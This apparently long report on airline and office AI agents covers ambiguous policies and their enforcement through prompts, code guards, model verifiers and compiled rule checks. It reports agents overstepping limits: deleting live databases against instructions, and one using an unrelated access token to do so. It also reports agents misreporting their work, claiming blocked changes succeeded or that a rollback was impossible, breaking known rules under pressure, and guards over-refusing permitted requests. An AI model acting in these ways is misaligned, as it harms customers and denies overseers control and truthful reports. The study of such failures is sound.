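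Sierra treated the compensation clause differently. In the original answers, two passengers who had not changed their bookings received certificates. In τ³-bench, these passengers refuse to change or cancel, and the correct answer is to give them nothing. GPT-5 had applied this reading in all four attempts at one of the original tasks and scored zero each time.

### How often readers disagree

People who work closely with the benchmark also disagree about how to read the compensation clause. Choi and colleagues defend the original answers, holding that a delayed passenger should qualify without changing the booking. Princeton HAL counts certificates issued "without required preconditions" among the errors in those answers.

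Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 presents the upgrade route as a loophole that leads to an outcome "the policy was designed to prevent", but the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the same route "insightful (and legitimate)". The model had found it without being told to look for workarounds.

Cao compares such disagreements to "circuit splits" in law, where courts reach different conclusions from the same text. The U.S. Supreme Court can settle a split between federal appeals courts. An airline's agents also need someone to settle their disagreements, or they will keep reading the policy differently from one passenger to the next.

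Borkakoty and colleagues measured how often models disagree when they apply a real company's policy. They combined 40 ambiguous return requests with ten simulated customers to make 400 scenarios, and gave each one to four models. Each scenario could end in one of seven results, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and a transfer to a person. All four models reached the same result in only 4.2% of scenarios, and all four reached different results in 13.3%.

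They also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios. Two runs of the same model matched 44.7% of the time on average, ranging from 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. Two models from different companies matched 26.7% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, matched only 21.1% of the time. For comparison, two random draws from the overall mix of results would match about 20% of the time.

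These numbers do not show how often ordinary returns are ambiguous, because the researchers built the requests around ambiguous clauses, and 35 of the 40 had already produced different results in a trial with repeated runs. The simulated customer also varied its replies, so the agents weren't always responding to the same conversation. But three people who read ten of the tasks also found them ambiguous. They marked an average of 4.1 results per task as plausible, and in nine of the ten tasks they disagreed about at least one result.

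Instructions about an agent's manner also changed the results. With all four models, agents told to be direct refused the most requests, and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. Part of the effect came from agents following their instructions, because the very helpful role allowed them to bend small rules.

All of these tests used single agents, so any conclusion about teams is an inference. If two runs of one model often reach different results, an eligibility agent and a booking agent built on that model could easily do the same. Different role instructions might make their results differ more. But if the first agent passes on its reading of the policy along with its verdict, the team could be more consistent than two separate agents. Testing this would mean giving a team ambiguous requests and recording how each agent read the policy.

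Similar problems appear in the documents AI developers write to govern their models. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. One asked for a confident paragraph promising a company's board 50% savings, with no caveats. Twelve models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of them.

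Disagreement between models from different companies is weak evidence that a rule is unclear, since each company trains its models on different principles. In a more relevant test, three models judged whether responses complied with the same document, OpenAI's specification. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.42. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the specification's wording.

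This study also suggests that comparing models' responses is an easy way to look for loopholes. Where OpenAI's models disagreed most, a majority of the judges found fault with all five models' responses in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. The researchers examined such cases and found principles that contradicted one another or had more than one meaning. An airline could likewise run several models on the same set of requests and start its audit with the clauses that apply where the responses differ. It would still need to read the policy clause by clause, because models can share an interpretation that the airline never intended.

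### Rewriting the clause

The most direct remedy is to reword the policy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the workarounds when the wording made clear that the airline wanted to prevent any path to a changed flight, not only a direct change, but it gives no figures for this test. This wording could also cause unwanted refusals, for example when a passenger wants a better seat for its own sake and asks the next day about a later flight.

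Cao suggests adding one sentence that forbids agents from proposing an upgrade to get around the ban unless the passenger explicitly asks for it. This fits both revised tasks in τ³-bench, but it favours passengers who already know about the workaround and doesn't define what counts as asking. The airline would do better to specify either that a ticket sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade, or that the restrictions always depend on the current cabin. Either rule would apply to every passenger and could later be turned into a check on tool calls.

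Borkakoty and colleagues tested clearer policy wording on 80 scenarios. They scored four models on four aspects of quality, and clarifying the policy improved 14 of the 16 scores. Fixed rules in the prompt for how the agent should resolve each case did worse on average than the clarified policy on all four aspects. The evidence that clearer text helps is modest because a language model did the scoring. Both versions were only text in a prompt, so the study didn't test hard constraints.

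Each new sentence needs the same four tests as the old ones, so rewriting is most worthwhile for clauses that come up often or involve money.

### Accepting several answers, or asking a person

A benchmark can also give credit for every defensible action or report scores on affected tasks separately, which makes comparisons between models fairer. On the original airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored about 70% in Anthropic's tests. On a version that Anthropic corrected for loopholes and other faults, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%, a gap of about ten points that the original scores did not show.

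An airline can less easily accept several answers. It may let agents use discretion over small gestures of goodwill, but two passengers with the same ticket will reasonably object if only one of them can change a flight. Accepting both readings also rewards people who keep asking until an agent agrees.

Letting an agent ask a person about an unclear rule gives it one advantage that a human employee has. This suits rare and expensive cases, where a delay does less harm than a wrong decision. In the Amazon scenarios, about 16% of conversations ended in a transfer to a person, and agents generally followed the policy more closely in these than in conversations that ended in a refund. But an agent has to recognise the ambiguity before it can ask, and GPT-5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking each stated their reading of the upgrade rule as settled fact. The airline could instead list the loopholes from its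 audit and instruct agents to refer any request that depends on one to a person. It should then add each ruling to the policy, or staff will have to answer the same question again.

### Learning the intended reading from feedback

PolicyBank, a method from Choi and colleagues, lets a system work out the intended reading of a policy from corrections made during testing before launch. A developer marks each run as right or wrong and explains what the agent should have done. A second agent reads the record of the run and the explanation, and updates a memory of rules organised by the actions the tools can perform. Each entry sets out when an action applies, what to verify, who is eligible, and how the correct reading differs from the policy's wording. The working agent can look up these entries during later conversations.

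The researchers selected ten tasks from τ²-bench whose official answers seemed to require something other than the written policy. They wrote three variations on each and gave them to the agent directly after the original. On the airline variations, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 1% of the time without the memory and 74% with it. With clarifications that people had written for each gap, the "human oracle", it succeeded 90% of the time. The share of the gap that PolicyBank closed was therefore:

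(0.74 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) ≈ 0.82

The paper's claim of "up to 82%" comes from this result. PolicyBank did less well on repeated attempts, where its pass^4 was 48%, compared with 87% for the human clarifications, so it closed only about 55% of the gap on that measure. When the developer marked runs right or wrong without explaining why, single-attempt success dropped to 31% and pass^4 to zero. The order of the tasks probably helped too, because the agent met each variation immediately after the relevant correction, whereas in a real service the next similar request might come weeks later.

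One entry concerns a written policy that limits refunds under travel insurance to health or weather reasons. After a correction, the system extended cover to other reasons, and then wrongly allowed a passenger to cancel by choice. Another correction led it to distinguish unforeseen events from voluntary cancellations. The rule improved, but only after a wrong decision that would have cost a real airline money.

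PolicyBank also depends on the developer being right. Its feedback came from the official answers in the original benchmark, including the compensation answers that τ³-bench reverses and the insurance answer that Cao considers wrong on any reading. The system therefore learned to match answers that other experts reject, and its score rose as it did so.

The airline could use PolicyBank more safely by letting it draft clarifications. The person in charge of the policy could check each draft against what the airline wants and add the approved ones to the text that all the agents use.

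## Deciding which rules to enforce in code and which to leave to judgment

Once an airline has decided what a rule means, it has to choose how to enforce it. It can leave the rule in the prompt, write a check in code, have a second model review each tool call, or refer the request to a person. Engineers disagree about how far code should replace the other three methods.

### The case for hard constraints

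Putting a rule in a prompt makes a model more likely to follow it but can't guarantee that it will. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her framework places each rule on two scales, one from fuzzy to strict definitions and the other from soft to hard enforcement. Soft enforcement depends on a model's output, while hard enforcement is carried out by fixed code.

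A rule to remove social security numbers is strict, and a simple pattern search can enforce it. A rule against flattering the user is fuzzy, so for now it can only be enforced softly. Some systems fall in between, splitting a loosely worded task into small steps, checking each one and repeating those that fail. Baracaldo criticizes relying only on a prompt to enforce strict rules, such as an instruction not to delete a database. She still wants the rule in the prompt, because it helps the agent plan, but says a company should not count that as enforcement.

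A check in code gives the same result whenever it gets the same data. If it blocks a change to a basic economy flight, it will block the same change again, however the passenger phrases the request. Engineers can test it before launch, and an auditor can read the rule and compare it with the log of decisions. Baracaldo recommends storing the rules separately from the code that intercepts the calls, as older access-control systems do, so that a company can update a rule without rewriting the application.

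A hard constraint also works when the model is wrong. A guard that reads the cabin from the reservation record would block the forbidden change even if the intake agent had written "economy". It would do so whether the agent had misread the policy, relied on another agent's error or followed an instruction hidden in a document.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, who had told it to make no changes. NDTV reports that Lemkin was running a 12-day coding experiment. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

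Replit responded by starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said would "prevent this categorically", according to Tom's Hardware. The company also announced a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without putting live code at risk. The separation would almost certainly have prevented the deletion, because the agent would have had no access to the live database, but it would not have prevented the false statement about recovery.

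In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, writes that a single call to the hosting provider, Railway, deleted the data and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The agent had hit a credential error and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete stored data.

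TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that PocketOS had to restore its service from a three-month-old backup. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent cited a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git manages versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover the call to a hosting provider that deleted the database, and a code check based on its wording would not have blocked that call.

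A guard on the agent's usual tools wouldn't have helped either, because the agent bypassed them. The provider had to enforce the constraint. Limiting the token to domain operations would have stopped the call, as would requiring a person to approve deletions. These two incidents show the damage a missing constraint can allow, but not how often agents break written instructions.

### The case for leaving rules to judgment

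A guard can enforce a rule only if it has the information the rule depends on. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, sorted 43 rules in the τ²-bench airline policy by the information a checker needs. Fourteen require only the tool call, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. By their labels, another ten require a lookup in the airline's records, and the remaining 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the passenger agreed to the price.

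Kang and colleagues count the rules that need a lookup along with the conversation rules, and conclude that a guard that sees only the call cannot enforce two thirds of the policy. But a guard in code can look up a record, as the code guards in their tests did. A fairer estimate of the share that code cannot enforce is 19 rules out of 43, or 44%.

Better programming doesn't help with those rules. Suppose a set of booking calls are identical, but only 80% follow a clear "yes" from the passenger. A guard that receives only the call must either allow them all and be wrong 20% of the time, or block them all and be wrong 80% of the time.

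Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. Suppose a guard gives each call a score between 0 and 1, and its mistakes are measured by squared error. The extra error from ignoring the history is then the average variance of p among identical calls. In the example, p is 1 for 80% of the calls and 0 for the others, so the extra error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

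Rules that depend on what a word means are hard to enforce in code, even when the guard has access to all the data. A programmer could define "unused" headphones as a pair with an intact seal, but the guard would then refuse a customer who opened the box and never switched them on. The code would apply that one definition to every case, and a sensible shop assistant would probably use a different one.

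Code also applies a wrong rule consistently. With one set of generated code guards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 58.5% of single attempts at airline tasks and had a pass^4 (the share of tasks completed in all four attempts) of 58%, so its results were extremely consistent. It scored 81.5% and 72% without the guards, which had blocked many changes that the policy permits. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) treats correct enforcement and useful work as separate questions, and a company should test for both.

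Rules also go out of date. A guard written to match τ²-bench's original answers on compensation would allow certificates that τ³-bench now counts as wrong. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of tasks built around a similar change. In one task, messages to staff state that a customer's renewal risk score is confidential, and in the other, that the company now shares it with customers. A filter in code would withhold the score in both cases until someone updated it, while a model could adapt at once.

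That flexibility is also a risk, because an agent that accepts a change of policy from a chat message may also accept false information from one. In another of their tasks, the researchers planted false messages about a support ticket's status in a workplace chat. Sixteen of the 19 models accepted the messages as true, and they reported the wrong status in 47 of 57 runs.

### How well current models comply without guards

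Recent evidence suggests that even the best models still need guards, which weakens what would be the strongest objection to building many of them. In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times each on 41 office tasks, using software that recorded and blocked every attempted change. The four best models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Amazon's Nova Pro, committed at least one violation in 22% to 24% of their runs.

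The instructions for most tasks contained no rule about safety or confidentiality, so these figures do not measure disobedience to written rules. Across all the models, 918 runs contained a violation, but only 13 of those involved an action that a stated policy forbade. Almost all 13 came from one task, in which a user pressed the agent to delete records that the company had to keep. Models attempted the forbidden deletion in about a fifth of that task's 57 runs. The total is therefore low partly because few tasks tested whether models follow a stated policy.

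A guard could have blocked the purge, but it would have done little to prevent false claims, the most common violation, which occurred in 290 runs. Typically, the software rejected a change and the agent then told a customer or colleague that it had gone through. A hard constraint can lead to such claims, so an airline that blocks calls should also compare the agent's final message with the log of completed actions.

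Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested written rules more directly in *Unfinished-Bench*. They gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in the user's request or in an internal document that the task pointed to. They also compared ordinary runs with "persistent" ones, in which the software told the agent to finish the job and sent it back to work whenever it stopped.

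| Where the rule appeared | Violations in ordinary runs | Violations in persistent runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the persistent runs that broke a document rule, the relevant text had appeared before the agent first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down before acting. A better document search would therefore have prevented few of these violations.

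Compliance varied widely between models. In persistent runs with document rules, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule 89.7% of the time, while GLM 5.3 broke it 1.0% of the time, or twice in 194 runs. The GLM result is good evidence that a model can follow rules under pressure without a guard. At that rate, though, 10,000 such conflicts would still produce about 100 violations, which may be acceptable for seat requests but not for deleted records. The study included no proprietary models, so its results don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

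A low violation rate can also mean that a model does little. Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates in the office tasks, but completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, compared with 88 of 123 for GPT-6 Astra. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the model that best avoided forbidden actions (95.2%) ranked 14th of 16 overall.

Airline results are less current. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to model providers, runs the airline tasks of Barres and colleagues itself. The highest score on November 20, 2026 was 80%, by GPT-5.1, but OpenRouter uses the test to compare providers, not to rank the newest models. Some of the failures may come from the seven tasks with ambiguous rules. Kang and colleagues looked separately at the 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. With no guard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all four attempts on 23 of them, and GPT 5.4 and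 Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so on 18.

### Checking calls with a second model

A model verifier is a guard whose verdict comes from a language model. It can read the conversation, so it can judge conditions that code can't check, but it can also be wrong in unpredictable ways. It counts as soft enforcement on Baracaldo's scale.

PolicyGuard, the system from Kang and colleagues, sits between the agent and the tools that change data. It lets calls that only read data pass without a check. Before launch, a language model prepares a checklist for each tool:

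1. It separates the tools that change data from those that only read it.
2. For each tool that changes data, it lists the limits and the steps the agent must complete first, with a note on how to verify each one. For a booking, these include offering insurance and getting the passenger's consent.
3. It collects the general rules in a separate file for people to review.
4. A second pass compares the checklists with the policy and corrects them.

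When the agent requests a change, the verifier receives the call, the conversation so far, the full policy and the checklist. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then lets the call through or blocks it. If the call is blocked, the agent gets a short explanation of what to do next, such as asking whether the passenger wants insurance. The full policy takes priority over the checklist.

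In the main test, the agent and the verifier ran on the same model. The table compares PolicyGuard with no guard. The last three columns show the number of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts and the average conversation time.

| Model | pass^4 | Refusal tasks (of 24) | Change tasks (of 26) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% → 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 | 39 → 58 |
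| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% → 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 | 68 → 112 |

Almost all the improvement came from refusing forbidden requests. The verifier did not clearly help agents complete permitted changes, but it did not reduce their success, as the code guards in the same study did. Gains were much smaller in retail and telecom, where PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4 added one successful task out of 114 in each.

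The conversation was essential. A version that saw the policy and the tool results, but not the dialogue between the agent and passenger, succeeded in none of 104 runs of the change tasks. The same version with the dialogue succeeded in 26%. A separate reviewer seems better than self-review. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, its pass^4 rose only to 50%. This fits Baracaldo's advice not to let a model guard itself, although PolicyGuard achieved its gains with a second copy of the same model.

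Running the verifier added about one or two cents to the cost of each conversation, an increase of 7% to 21%. The delay is a bigger drawback, at 13 to 45 seconds on average. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini to check GPT 5.4's calls removed nearly all of the delay, but halved the gain in pass^4 to six points.

Kang and colleagues also describe individual errors by the verifier. It once accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, and once accepted a flight that didn't exist. Ordinary checks in the booking system's code rejected both calls. The verifier also blocked a change for lack of the explicit "yes" that the checklist required, although the passenger had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead".

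The checklist contains errors. When Kang and colleagues compared it with the 43 airline rules, it covered 34 exactly and eight partly, and omitted one, which says passengers can't change cabin once they have flown part of a trip. It also listed a limit of three free bags for some passengers where the policy allows four, and a few items were stricter than the policy. The verifier can correct such mistakes because it also reads the policy, but it won't always.

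Passengers can also try to mislead the agent. When the simulated passenger insisted that a supervisor had already approved the request, the agent's rate of succeeding in all four attempts at a refusal task fell from 100% to 87.5%. The instruction to trust tool results over a passenger's claims helped, since the unguarded agent's rate was only 75%.

### Training a guard on executed cases

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a smaller model to act as a guard. They started from rule templates, such as a limit on transfers, and filled in the tools and amounts for simulated businesses. An attacker model wrote requests meant to produce either a forbidden or a permitted tool call. A task agent that hadn't seen the policy proposed a call, and the software ran it on a database that it could reset.

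A judge model then labelled the call using the policy and the recorded result. The researchers kept only cases that a rule checker in code could also decide, and trained the guard to reach the right verdict from the information available before the call ran. Over ten rounds, they added new attack strategies, so later requests targeted the guard's weaknesses.

The main test had 1,070 cases, half of them violations. With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 made a forbidden call in 14.8% of the cases designed to produce one, and refused 8.8% of the permitted requests. The trained guard, based on Qwen3-14B, checked calls from an agent without the policy. It missed violations in 8.2% of cases and blocked 7.5% of the permitted ones. Results were similar on 304 cases from unfamiliar scenarios in the same simulator.

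Training made the guard stricter as well as more accurate. Before training, the same model missed 19.6% of forbidden cases and blocked only 3.6% of permitted ones. The trained guard also performed badly on a different benchmark, where it blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 compliant runs. Each run contained about 15 calls, and one false alarm was enough to spoil it.

Shang and colleagues say that companies can use code checks where complete ones exist, and they propose the trained guard for rules that nobody has encoded. But they tested it only on rules that code could decide, such as amount limits and forbidden hours, so the results give little evidence about rules that depend on meaning, where a model verifier would be most useful. They also didn't compare the guard with code checks or measure what it costs to run.

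### A sorting test for five airline rules

Even a fairly accurate guard can block far more permitted requests than forbidden ones, because most passengers make permitted requests. If 2% of requests would break a rule, a guard with the error rates above would miss one or two of the 20 forbidden requests in every 1,000 and wrongly block about 73 of the 980 permitted ones. The test cases were deliberately difficult, so an airline would probably see fewer errors, but it would still have to weigh the false refusals against the harm the guard prevents.

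Four questions help to decide where a rule belongs:

- Can a program observe the condition? If the answer is in the tool call or a database, code is usually the best choice. If it is in the conversation, a model has to read it. If two careful employees would disagree about what the rule requires, a person should decide.
- Can the company reverse the harm? A wrong seat assignment takes a minute to fix, but a deleted record may be gone. The harder a mistake is to undo, the less a company should rely on a model's verdict alone.
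- How often do exceptions occur? Code suits rules with few exceptions, or with exceptions that it can check. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the most common way to break a rule was an emergency option that required a reason but didn't verify it.
- What does a false refusal cost? If the passenger only has to answer another question, a strict check is reasonable. If she misses a funeral because the guard blocked a permitted change, the desk needs a quick way to reach a person.

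Hospitals have long handled exceptions with what security specialists call "break-the-glass" rules. Baracaldo describes an emergency doctor who may open a patient's chart without being the patient's regular physician. The airline can also allow exceptions if its code verifies the emergency, for example by checking that the airline itself cancelled the flight.

The table applies the four questions to five rules from the airline policy.

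| Rule | Can code see the condition? | Can the airline undo a mistake? | Exceptions | Cost of a false refusal | Send to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number of passengers on a booking cannot change | Yes | Usually | None, even for human staff | Low | Code |
| Basic economy flights cannot change | Yes, once the airline settles the upgrade question | Only if the old seat is still free | Few | Passenger stuck on the wrong day | Code |
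| The passenger must agree before any change | No, it depends on the conversation | Depends on the change | None | One more question | Model |
| Insured passengers can cancel for health or weather reasons | Only the insurance, not the reason | Difficult once the seat is resold | Some unclear reasons | A sick passenger loses a refund | Model |
| Delayed passengers can receive a certificate | Partly, but the clause is ambiguous | Only until the passenger uses it | Unknown | A short wait | Person |

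Until the airline settles the upgrade question, basic economy requests that depend on an upgrade should go to a person.

The airline can enforce the consent rule in code if its website shows the passenger the exact change and price, with a button to confirm. The system can record the confirmation, and the guard can check for it. This would also avoid disputes over whether "please go ahead" counts as a "yes". On the phone, a model would still have to judge the reply.

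The insurance rule should be split between code and the model. Code can check that the passenger bought insurance and hasn't flown any part of the trip, which leaves the model to judge only whether the insurance covers the stated reason. If that is unclear, the model should pass the case to a person rather than refuse, because the passenger may be ill and the refund may be large.

For the certificate, code can enforce the limit of $50 per passenger while a person decides who qualifies. Once those decisions have established how to interpret the clause, code can handle most cases. This helps because people are likely to read requests less carefully as the number of requests grows.

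## Turning a written policy into checks on tool calls

Once an airline has decided which rules to enforce in code, engineers can write the checks by hand, but a long policy takes time to translate and may change often. Several recent systems therefore use a language model to draft the checks. People still have to verify the draft before a guard enforces it.

### From a clause to a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler, a program that translates a written policy into rules for a guard. It works as follows:

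1. The compiler splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when" with a condition from a fixed list, and name the tools that the rule should cover.
3. The compiler compares every proposal with the descriptions of the tools, and repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. The model makes its proposals five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that win a majority.
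5. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with its source clause, and reports every repair and rejection.

For each domain, people list the conditions, write the code that tests them, and record which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The list for the three domains of τ²-bench has 34 conditions. Some, such as "too many passengers", closely match a clause of the policy, so people have done part of the interpretation before the model matches clauses to conditions and tools.

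For the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model paired the condition that the cabin is basic economy with the tool that updates a reservation's flights. The compiler confirmed that the tool exists and takes a reservation number, which is needed to check the condition. The resulting rule blocks the tool whenever the reservation is in basic economy.

The five rounds produced 79 proposals for the airline policy and 53 for the retail policy. The compiler then removed faulty rules and merged duplicates, leaving ten airline rules and five retail rules.

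### What the guard counts as a fact

A forbidding rule blocks a call while its condition is true, whereas a precondition blocks a call until its condition is true. They behave differently when the guard is missing a fact.

Suppose an agent tries to change a flight before reading the reservation, so the guard has no record of the cabin. Without that record, the rule forbidding changes to basic economy flights isn't triggered and doesn't block the call. The airline also has a precondition that the passenger must confirm each change, and the guard blocks the call if it has no record of a confirmation.

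For this reason, the compiler uses preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Requiring the agent to read the reservation first would close the gap in the basic economy rule, but none of the ten airline rules includes this precondition. In a test with Llama-3.3-70B, the guard failed to block only two violations, and in both the agent made changes without reading the reservation first.

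The guard takes facts only from tool results and from what the user writes. It ignores the agent's own statements because the agent may be mistaken, or may repeat a false statement from a document, such as a note that the customer has already approved a transfer. If the guard accepted such statements, the agent could satisfy a rule just by asserting that it had complied.

Fixed code can still misclassify a user's request. In one travel task, the guard rejected a legitimate request to "add an event" to a calendar because the request contained none of the verbs the guard checked for. Kang and colleagues point out a similar weakness in another system's airline policy, which searches the conversation for keywords and can miss a paraphrase.

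The guard also accepts each confirmation only once, which prevents an agent from changing the details between attempts. In one airline run, this rule stopped a booking that the passenger wanted. The passenger had agreed to the booking, but the first call failed because of a formatting error, and the guard blocked the retry because the first call had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the passenger to confirm again. Instead, it blamed a system restriction and transferred the case to a person.

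### Rules that cannot work as written

The retail policy requires agents to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up the customer's identity, so no conversation could have got past its first step. The compiler had a record that these two tools satisfy the condition, so it exempted them from the rule.

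The table shows how many proposals had each kind of structural defect.

| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The condition needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
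| The rule covers every tool and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

One confirmation rule would have made the agent ask for approval before checking a flight's status. Some rules proposed for the airline required authentication, but the airline has no authentication tool, so the guard would have permanently blocked the tools those rules covered.

Yu and colleagues repeated the process on a separate set of proposals with all the checks turned off. Eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. Turning off only the majority vote added one rule in each domain, and neither was broken in this way. Most of the benefit therefore came from the comparison with the tool descriptions, which needs no language model and takes milliseconds.

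A larger model doesn't remove the need for these checks. When a hosted frontier model proposed the airline rules, six of its 91 proposals needed an argument that the tool didn't take. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have blocked every call.

### Replaying past conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still block the wrong calls. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate.

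To find such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations in which the agent worked without a guard and the benchmark scored the run as successful. They apply the new rules to each tool call and count how many calls are blocked. The telecom rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (96%). The same condition covered the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, but blocked none of its 44 calls. The engineer could therefore remove the payment request from the rule and keep the rest.

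The researchers flag a rule for a particular tool if it refuses at least 90% of the calls to that tool in successful runs. This threshold is high enough that the airline rules were not flagged for refusing five of six bookings and 31 of 43 flight updates. Most of these refusals were reasonable on a strict reading of the policy, because the agents had made a second change without getting a second confirmation. But the test also missed a rule for basic economy tickets that blocks upgrades the policy permits. Someone should read a sample of the refused calls for every rule, whatever its refusal rate.

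A replay can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal, because the recorded conversation continues as if the call had gone through. A replay also requires past conversations, so a new service has to run a trial first.

### Fewer violations and fewer changes

The main tests used gemma-4-26B, an open model with 26 billion parameters. It attempted each airline task five times and each retail task four times, with and without the guard.

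| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Success in a single attempt | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success in every attempt | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Success with no rule broken | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

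The guard prevented many forbidden changes. In retail, the agents made almost as many changes as before, so inactivity doesn't explain the improvement. Task success in retail fell slightly, possibly by chance. The airline gains in consistency were statistically significant for two, three and four attempts, but not for one or five.

The airline agents made only a third as many changes with the guard. By the count Kang and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse, so an agent that never changed anything could pass up to 48% of them. With Llama-3.3-70B, the guard raised single-attempt success from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). Those 250 runs contained only 28 changes, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change. Most of Llama's improvement may therefore come from blocking harmful actions in tasks where the agent should have changed nothing. Blocking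 those actions is valuable, but the improvement doesn't show that the guarded agent can complete permitted changes.

The violation rates also depend on the reference rules used to count violations. Yu and colleagues wrote these rules themselves, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. They are separate from the rules that the guard enforces, but they cover only part of each policy. They also require a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the airline rate without the guard drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%.

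The researchers audited their count by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge 160 of the changes. It agreed with the reference rules only about half the time. From the transcripts, they found that many of the disagreements were errors by Claude or differences over what counts as confirmation. But they also found two retail clauses that the reference rules had missed, one on where refunds can go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Adding these clauses raised the guarded retail rate from 3.3% to 6.9%. The compiler had missed them too, so the original count had made the guard look better than it was.

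A company with a stronger model should expect a guard to help less, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled nearly all the refusal tasks without one in the tests described earlier.

### False refusals and remaining faults

The basic economy rule has a serious flaw. The policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights, but the airline's booking system uses one tool to change both flights and cabins, and the compiled rule blocks that tool entirely. The researchers examined refusals in runs that had succeeded without the guard. This rule caused 15 of them, all in response to attempts to change only the cabin. At least four were clearly false refusals. In the other 11, the agents may have broken other rules, such as how to present the price, but the basic economy rule was still the wrong reason to block them.

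The airline passenger who offers to pay for an upgrade could not buy it, although both the strict and the lenient readings of the policy allow the purchase. A better rule would compare the flights in the tool call with those on the reservation and block the call only if they differ.

The reference rules contain the same mistake as the compiled airline rules. When the researchers replayed the compiled rules on the unguarded conversations, the reference rules matched all 228 refusals, but this match can't reveal an error that both sets of rules share.

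The compiler proposed rules for only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy, leaving some clauses without rules. All three remaining airline violations concerned a clause on baggage charges. A missing rule causes no error message, so the person reviewing the compiler's output should go through the original policy and account for every clause without a rule.

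Two rules can also work separately but block each other when combined. Suppose one rule requires the agent to authenticate the passenger before reading a reservation, and another requires it to read the reservation before authenticating the passenger. Each condition has a tool that can satisfy it, so both rules pass the compiler's checks, but neither tool can ever run. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and their guard loaded it without reporting an error.

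An engineer can test for such a deadlock by starting with an empty conversation and listing the tools that the guard would allow. The engineer then adds the facts those tools could provide and checks which other tools become available. Any tool that never becomes available needs attention.

The company behind NOMOS has published the rules but not the compiler or the code that tests each condition. Others can therefore inspect what the guard enforces but can't reproduce the results.

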